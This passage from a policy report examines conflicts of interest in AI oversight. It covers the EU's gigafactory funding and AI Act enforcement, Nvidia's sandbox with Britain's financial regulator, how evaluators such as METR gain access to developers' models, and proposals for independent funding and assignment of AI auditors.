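The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution, which would bring the public total to €10 billion or more.

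*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) let the EU either help buy the computing equipment or promise to buy time on it. EuroHPC chose to buy time. Once a consortium signs a contract, it has up to 18 months to open the gigafactory and pass a technical audit. The EU and the participating countries start paying only after that, in instalments over five years. If the gigafactory never opens, they owe nothing under this contract. London's taxpayers had much less protection when they guaranteed 95% of Metronet's loans.

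The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If national governments match the full 17%, the public share reaches 34%, but this excludes running costs, so companies still carry most of the financial risk. They must also commit to an expansion plan before they know whether the EU will help pay for it.

Companies have become less enthusiastic. Some doubt that enough European customers want to rent computing power for training models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 to give countries time to finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large projects moved from 12 November to 3 December 2026,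 and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

Some governments would hold more roles than the Commission. The Spanish government belongs to a consortium bidding for a gigafactory, along with the Catalan government, Banco Santander, Telefónica, the construction company ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Spain has also agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, and it has a national agency that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. If the bid succeeds, the Spanish state will help run the gigafactory, buy its services and police some of the AI systems companies develop there.

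### The Commission as promoter and enforcer

The AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026, three days after the gigafactory competition opened, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself and restrict or withdraw them from the market.

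The Commission's AI Office does this work inside DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy. The office has separate units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, while others promote AI research and innovation. A different directorate of DG CONNECT handles supercomputer policy. EuroHPC, a separate legal body, runs the gigafactory competition and signs the contracts, and independent experts assess the bids.

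These divisions are real, but both directorates answer to the same director-general and to the same commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The Commission also represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board, which chooses the winners. Once a gigafactory opens, the Commission and the funding governments will sit on a public body that must approve major financial restructuring, changes of control and sensitive access agreements with foreign companies.

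Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had expected four or five applicants but received 77 expressions of interest, and that it then gave interested companies a lot of support in forming consortia to bid, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She called the latest delay very regrettable and stressed that EuroHPC would make the decisions. It is ordinary to promote a large project this way, but doing so gives her a political interest in its success while her department enforces the AI Act.

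The conflict could arise over models that the EU helps to create. The 2026 regulation allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to European projects developing open frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second and often achieves about 40% of that in training. A large gigafactory with 40,000 of them would pass the threshold in about a week. Using 17% of the chips, the most the EU could buy, it would take about six weeks. The AI Office might then have to restrict a model that the EU had paid to train and presented as proof of Europe's independence.

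Large American companies could create a different conflict. The tender lets "hyperscalers", the biggest cloud companies, become major customers of a gigafactory. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies able to make these facilities profitable will probably include those that already dominate Europe's cloud market. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop general-purpose models. If one of them rented a third of a gigafactory and the AI Office found that its latest model broke the rules, the company might respond to a large fine by cutting its European spending. The project would then lose a customer that another part of DG CONNECT wanted to keep.

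There is no public evidence that this has weakened enforcement. The competition has no winners yet, and the Commission has had its powers to fine developers for only a few months. There is some evidence that the department can act against powerful companies. In December 2025 it was responsible for fining the social network X €120 million under the EU's separate rules on online platforms. X belongs to the same group as the AI developer xAI, but it had no known part in the gigafactories, so the fine is weak evidence of how the department would treat a partner.

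If a consortium includes a technology supplier, the regulation requires its contract to contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" concerning that supplier. This should help prevent a problem like Metronet's, whose owners were also its main contractors. The safeguards do not cover the Commission's own position. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias, while the Commission enforces the rules on the most powerful models through one of its own policy departments. Moving that work to an agency with a protected director would create a stronger separation. It would be quicker to have another commissioner decide any case that involves a gigafactory's partner or main customer.

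### Nvidia and Britain's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, announced a "Supercharged Sandbox" with Nvidia in June 2025 and opened it that October. Banks and start-ups can use it to try out early AI ideas with Nvidia's computing power and software. The announcement did not include the monetary value of Nvidia's contribution.

The FCA regulates the firms that depend on the sandbox. It does not ordinarily regulate Nvidia, although the Treasury can place a technology supplier under the financial regulators' oversight if its failure could threaten the financial system. If Nvidia left, firms would lose a place to experiment, but the FCA could look for another supplier. It could also still supervise the firms, because it does not need Nvidia's chips to investigate a bank.

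Nvidia probably benefits commercially, because firms that build their first AI product with its software have a reason to keep buying its chips, and the FCA's involvement may make that choice look safer. The FCA also has a reason to want the sandbox to succeed, because a 2023 law gave it a secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness. The FCA could reduce Nvidia's advantage by offering a second supplier's hardware. It should also ensure that staff who help a firm with a product in the sandbox do not later decide whether that product broke FCA rules.

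### What the government testers have

The UK AI Security Institute has advertised priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The public has already paid for the chips, so Nvidia cannot easily take them back after a critical report about one of its models or partners, but Britain will still need a supplier when they wear out or become obsolete.

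NIST's announcements about its agreements with developers do not quantify the computing power available to CAISI. CAISI's budget suggests that it could not buy much at commercial prices. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, a million H100 hours, the amount Voltage Park gave to academics, would cost a quarter of CAISI's regular annual funding. The Energy Department's supercomputers would be an obvious alternative for research and for testing open models, if CAISI could get enough time on them.

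### Dependence, favouritism and rescue

A supplier could plausibly punish a tester for a bad result by cutting off its computing power, but there is no known case of this. The nearest evidence concerns access to models, as when British officials dropped their request for weights to keep developers friendly. Threatening to cut off computing power should be less effective than threatening to withhold an unreleased model, because chips are easier to replace. But Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a tester that rents from one of them may be relying on a shareholder in the company it is testing. Paying in advance for a fixed amount of computing power would remove much of the supplier's leverage, and storing secret test questions on government machines would protect them from the supplier.

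There is some evidence of favouritism, but only in the form of commercial advantage. NAIRR's donors could attach their gifts to particular uses, and the FCA introduces firms to Nvidia's products. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. This may be sensible, since few companies make suitable chips, but it gives three American suppliers an early connection to projects meant to make Europe more independent. None of this evidence shows that a regulator has treated a partner more leniently.

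Public–private partnerships in London and Greece provide strong evidence that governments face pressure to rescue failing projects, but there is no such evidence from AI yet. The gigafactory contracts reduce this danger by delaying payment, and the EU does not own shares in the consortia. National governments that join a consortium may have more to lose. If a gigafactory struggled to find customers, the EU and its members could also keep it open by using the expansion money to buy more computing time than they needed, and officials could describe this as the expansion they had always planned.

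The contract price could make such a rescue harder to see. Bidders must offer a price for the whole contract, and the cost per unit of performance cannot rise in the second phase, but computing often becomes cheaper. If market prices fell by 25% a year, a price fixed today would be about three times the market price after four years. A public buyer could keep to its contract and still give the operator a large subsidy. Publishing the market price next to the contract price each year would reveal the subsidy.

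### Testing without company hardware

Supporters of these arrangements can reasonably argue that public bodies would do far less testing and research without them. American academics would lose a large part of the NAIRR pilot's resources. CAISSI could not afford to run every demanding test on hardware it rented itself, and many projects would have to wait for time on public supercomputers. Refusing company help to avoid a possible conflict of interest could leave dangerous behaviour undiscovered.

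This argument is strongest for general research, where a supplier usually has little to gain from a particular answer and academics can often find other support. It is weaker for official tests that could embarrass the supplier or a company it partly owns. Those tests need much less computing than a gigafactory provides. A facility with 40,000 H100 equivalents could supply Voltage Park's million hours in just over a day. The EU could reserve a few days a year of its own share of each gigafactory for the AI Office and outside evaluators, so they would not have to ask a developer for computing. To test closed models, they would still need either the weights or permission to run the model on the developer's machines.

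## Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Even with its own computing time, an outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. Third-party auditors are assessors outside both the developer and the government, and developers mostly decide which ones examine them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe two usual routes, in which a developer either agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one. Either way the developer controls the terms, and some have limited what evaluators could see or given them very little time.

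Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages therefore received top ratings. The US government had officially designated these agencies, but that did not stop banks from shopping for a lenient one.

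### How two evaluators get their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has evaluated models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But developers give it free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which they bill for use. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

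METR therefore loses no fee if it writes a harsh report, which removes the most direct incentive to please a developer. It could still lose the tokens and, more importantly, access to unreleased models, which donations cannot buy. METR could reduce its dependence a little by paying for the tokens it uses in its own research.

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company it evaluates. Kalkar and colleagues cite the deal as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for evaluation. One evaluation fee probably matters little to a company of Accenture's size, but a consultancy can earn much more by helping businesses use a developer's models than by testing them.

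In US accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop AI auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Their rule would not cover a consultancy's work for those companies' customers.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), independent evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part of this standard, but no evaluator of unreleased models can fully meet the operational part while developers are free to refuse access.

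### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR used to work mainly from what companies sent it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts of the report and other materials from Anthropic, and had to assume that many of the company's answers were honest.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its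 discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's position had softened by 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment staff. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. The six work separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

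Newer evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights after the review. Limiting a new evaluator's access at first is sensible for security, but it also lets the company reserve greater access and publication rights for evaluators whose early work it likes.

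Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Bank examiners also work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices.

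In November METR published a separate review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may have welcomed news of faster progress. But no company wants to hear that its risk report is misleading, so the review is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings.

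However, readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not test the narrower redaction rules that apply to them.

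OpenAI has moved more slowly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company had dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the two employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less even with good formal access, much as the FAA did not hear what Boeing's authorised staff knew.

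### What the accord and the new laws require

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's wording.

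According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company can choose its own auditor because the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor. The accord also does not specify who pays. The company's board committee sees the results, but none of the accord's four commitments requires the company to show them to the government or the public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the deal as telling companies to police themselves. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later.

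Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits a legal requirement rather than a promise. Kalkar and colleagues report that under SB 315, which became law in July 2026, large frontier developers must have an annual third-party audit for catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law does not specify an authority to approve them, so developers will presumably choose and pay their own. If so, "financially independent" can only exclude ties other than the audit fee, even though that fee could be the most important tie when an auditor has very few clients.

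California passed two laws in September 2026 that provide for checks on AI auditors but do not require audits. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official status as an "independent verification organisation" by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits but will not approve the auditors. Under either state's approach, a developer could still choose the most lenient qualified firm, as banks did with officially designated rating agencies.

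Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which companies that pass verification can use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also a stronger reason to look for an auditor who will pass them.

Two federal proposals would add licensing for auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June would give most of the licensing to CAISI, which is part of that department. The Commerce Department also holds the government's Intel shares, so under either proposal a part-owner of the AI industry would decide who may audit it.

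Developers are also trying to influence what an audit can lead to. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. With such a narrow trigger, most unfavourable findings would have no legal consequences, no matter how independent the auditor was.

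### Proposals to separate payment from choice

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, collect fees from participating developers and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer pick a lenient firm, and the auditor would not need that developer's goodwill to get more work. The fees would also help new firms enter the market.

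The plan's main weakness is that developers would choose whether to pay the fees, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. Companies that expected a good result might join to reassure customers or insurers. Their competitors' absence might then look suspicious, but only if customers cared enough to notice.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around. People moving in either direction between industry and auditing would observe a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

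An auditor with no financial ties to a developer may still not see enough to verify its claims. Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, to AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a fully independent auditor must take some of the developer's claims on trust. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that could gain work or influence if governments adopted the paper's recommendations.

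Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for payment. An audit would proceed as follows:

1. Developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as auditors, and for what kind of work.
3. Qualified auditors bid by submitting a plan that describes the system, the test methods and the evidence they need. A separately governed fund administrator checks the quality of each plan before comparing prices.
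4. The developer can object to an auditor because of a documented conflict or lack of expertise, but cannot choose a replacement. An arbitration authority settles disputes over access.
5. The administrator pays the auditor for reaching agreed milestones, whatever the result.
6. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of the result, its scope and its limitations.

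An auditor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Companies and evaluators could adopt this rule now, without any new institution. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original auditor could block.

The plan would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. An evaluator with shares in Google or Amazon could still have an indirect interest in Anthropic, which both companies partly own. Auditors would also depend on one fund administrator for their work. At present an evaluator that offends one developer can work for another, but an auditor that offended the administrator could lose all its assignments. Published assignment rules and a right of appeal would make this less likely.

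### Applying the Gujarat method to AI

Both the clearinghouse and the common fund resemble the Gujarat pollution trial, which combined random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy. Central payment would transfer to AI most easily because it works with any number of auditors. It would help with commercial auditors but change little at METR, which takes no fees. Auditors would still have other reasons to please a developer, such as future jobs. Kalkar and colleagues, quoting research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describe another, the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff.

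Repeat measurements are harder for AI, because a model may behave differently each time. Two auditors who each make 20 runs have the same 67% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 2% of them. The chance that exactly one of them sees it is

2 × 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 44%

Two honest auditors would therefore disagree almost half the time, and an accuracy bonus based on such checks would reward luck. With 200 runs each, the chance of disagreement falls to about 4%, but the computing bill rises tenfold. It would be cheaper for the second auditor to rescore the first one's saved transcripts, which would catch false reporting but not a badly chosen test. Until there are better methods, paying for completed work, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, is safer than paying for accuracy.

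Random assignment depends on having enough auditors to choose from. Suppose that five developers, A to E, each need one audit a year, and that six auditors can each do one. Three auditors have no ties to any developer. Of the other three, one has a tie to A, one to B and one to C. A simple lottery can assign the auditors in 720 ways. The chance that at least one developer draws the auditor tied to it is

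3/6 − 3/30 + 1/120 ≈ 41%

The first term adds up the three auditors' one-in-six chances, and the others correct for draws that include more than one tied pair. Random assignment can still work with a few known ties, because an administrator can forbid those three pairs and draw from the remaining 426 possible assignments.

Stricter rules would soon leave too few auditors, however. An auditor tied to one developer might also be too harsh on that developer's competitors. If the administrator therefore excluded every auditor with a tie, only three would remain, and two developers would have no auditor. Repeat audits would be difficult even if the administrator forbade only the three tied pairs. Five auditors would be busy, so only one would be free to repeat a randomly chosen audit, and about one time in nine that auditor would have a tie to the developer concerned.

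The example also assumes that any auditor can examine any model. In practice, a biosecurity group may be unable to test a model's hacking skills, so some developers might have only one or two suitable auditors. With five developers, one poor match could affect a fifth of the industry, whereas it hardly mattered among the hundreds of factories in the Gujarat study. Choosing the most expert auditor without a relevant conflict, and drawing lots only to break ties, would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

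### Cost, secrecy and political control

Thorough audits are expensive. Giving each of five developers a resident team of 30 people, five times the size of METR's, would cost $75 million a year at an assumed $500,000 a person. That is more than seven times CAISI's regular budget, but less than 1% of the $15 billion to $20 billion that OpenAI was aiming to raise in November 2026. Large developers can afford it, and a sliding scale of fees would protect smaller ones. Finding 150 qualified people who do not already work for a developer would be harder, which is a good reason to phase in compulsory audits and spend some of the fees on training.

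Security is a more serious objection. Each new auditor learns secrets that could help a competitor, so frequent rotation exposes those secrets to more people. Companies and evaluators have discussed barring embedded staff from working at two developers at once. Suppose that in the example an auditor also had to wait a year before moving between developers. Five of the six auditors would have to stay where they were or sit out the next year, so at most one developer could get a new auditor without another going unaudited. Rotation, which is meant to keep auditors from growing too close to a company, would almost stop.

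Auditors can protect secrets in other ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of a team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues would also have the oversight body check each auditor's security and withdraw the auditor's status if it mishandled information. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. These precautions cannot remove the risk of a leak, but they would let auditors move between developers more often than a long waiting period would.

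Publishing the tests could also show an adversary what to evade. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, replies that governments publish the algorithms that protect their own systems, and that people trust these algorithms because they are public. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. His comparison is only partly convincing, because a published encryption method still relies on a secret key, whereas a developer can train a model on published test questions. Auditors could publish their methods and past questions while keeping new ones secret.

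A federal clearinghouse would also give the government more control over audits. The White House has already stopped CAISI from publishing assessments, and officials could put similar pressure on a clearinghouse that assigned auditors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore use agencies to oversee private auditors. That would keep officials out of the testing, but they could still influence which firm was hired.

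Industry control is one alternative. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body funded by the leading developers and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokers. Companies could volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this places the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Voluntary funding would also let a developer threaten to leave after a bad result.

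A non-profit funded by compulsory fees would be less exposed to either kind of pressure. The United States has one for accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Those companies must pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI equivalent would still need someone to appoint its board and approve its budget. The legislature should not give that job to the Commerce Department, or to any other department that holds shares in the companies under audit. The FDA negotiates its fees with drug companies every five years. The legislature should fix the AI body's fees for longer than that, so that developers have fewer chances to bargain over how auditors do their work.
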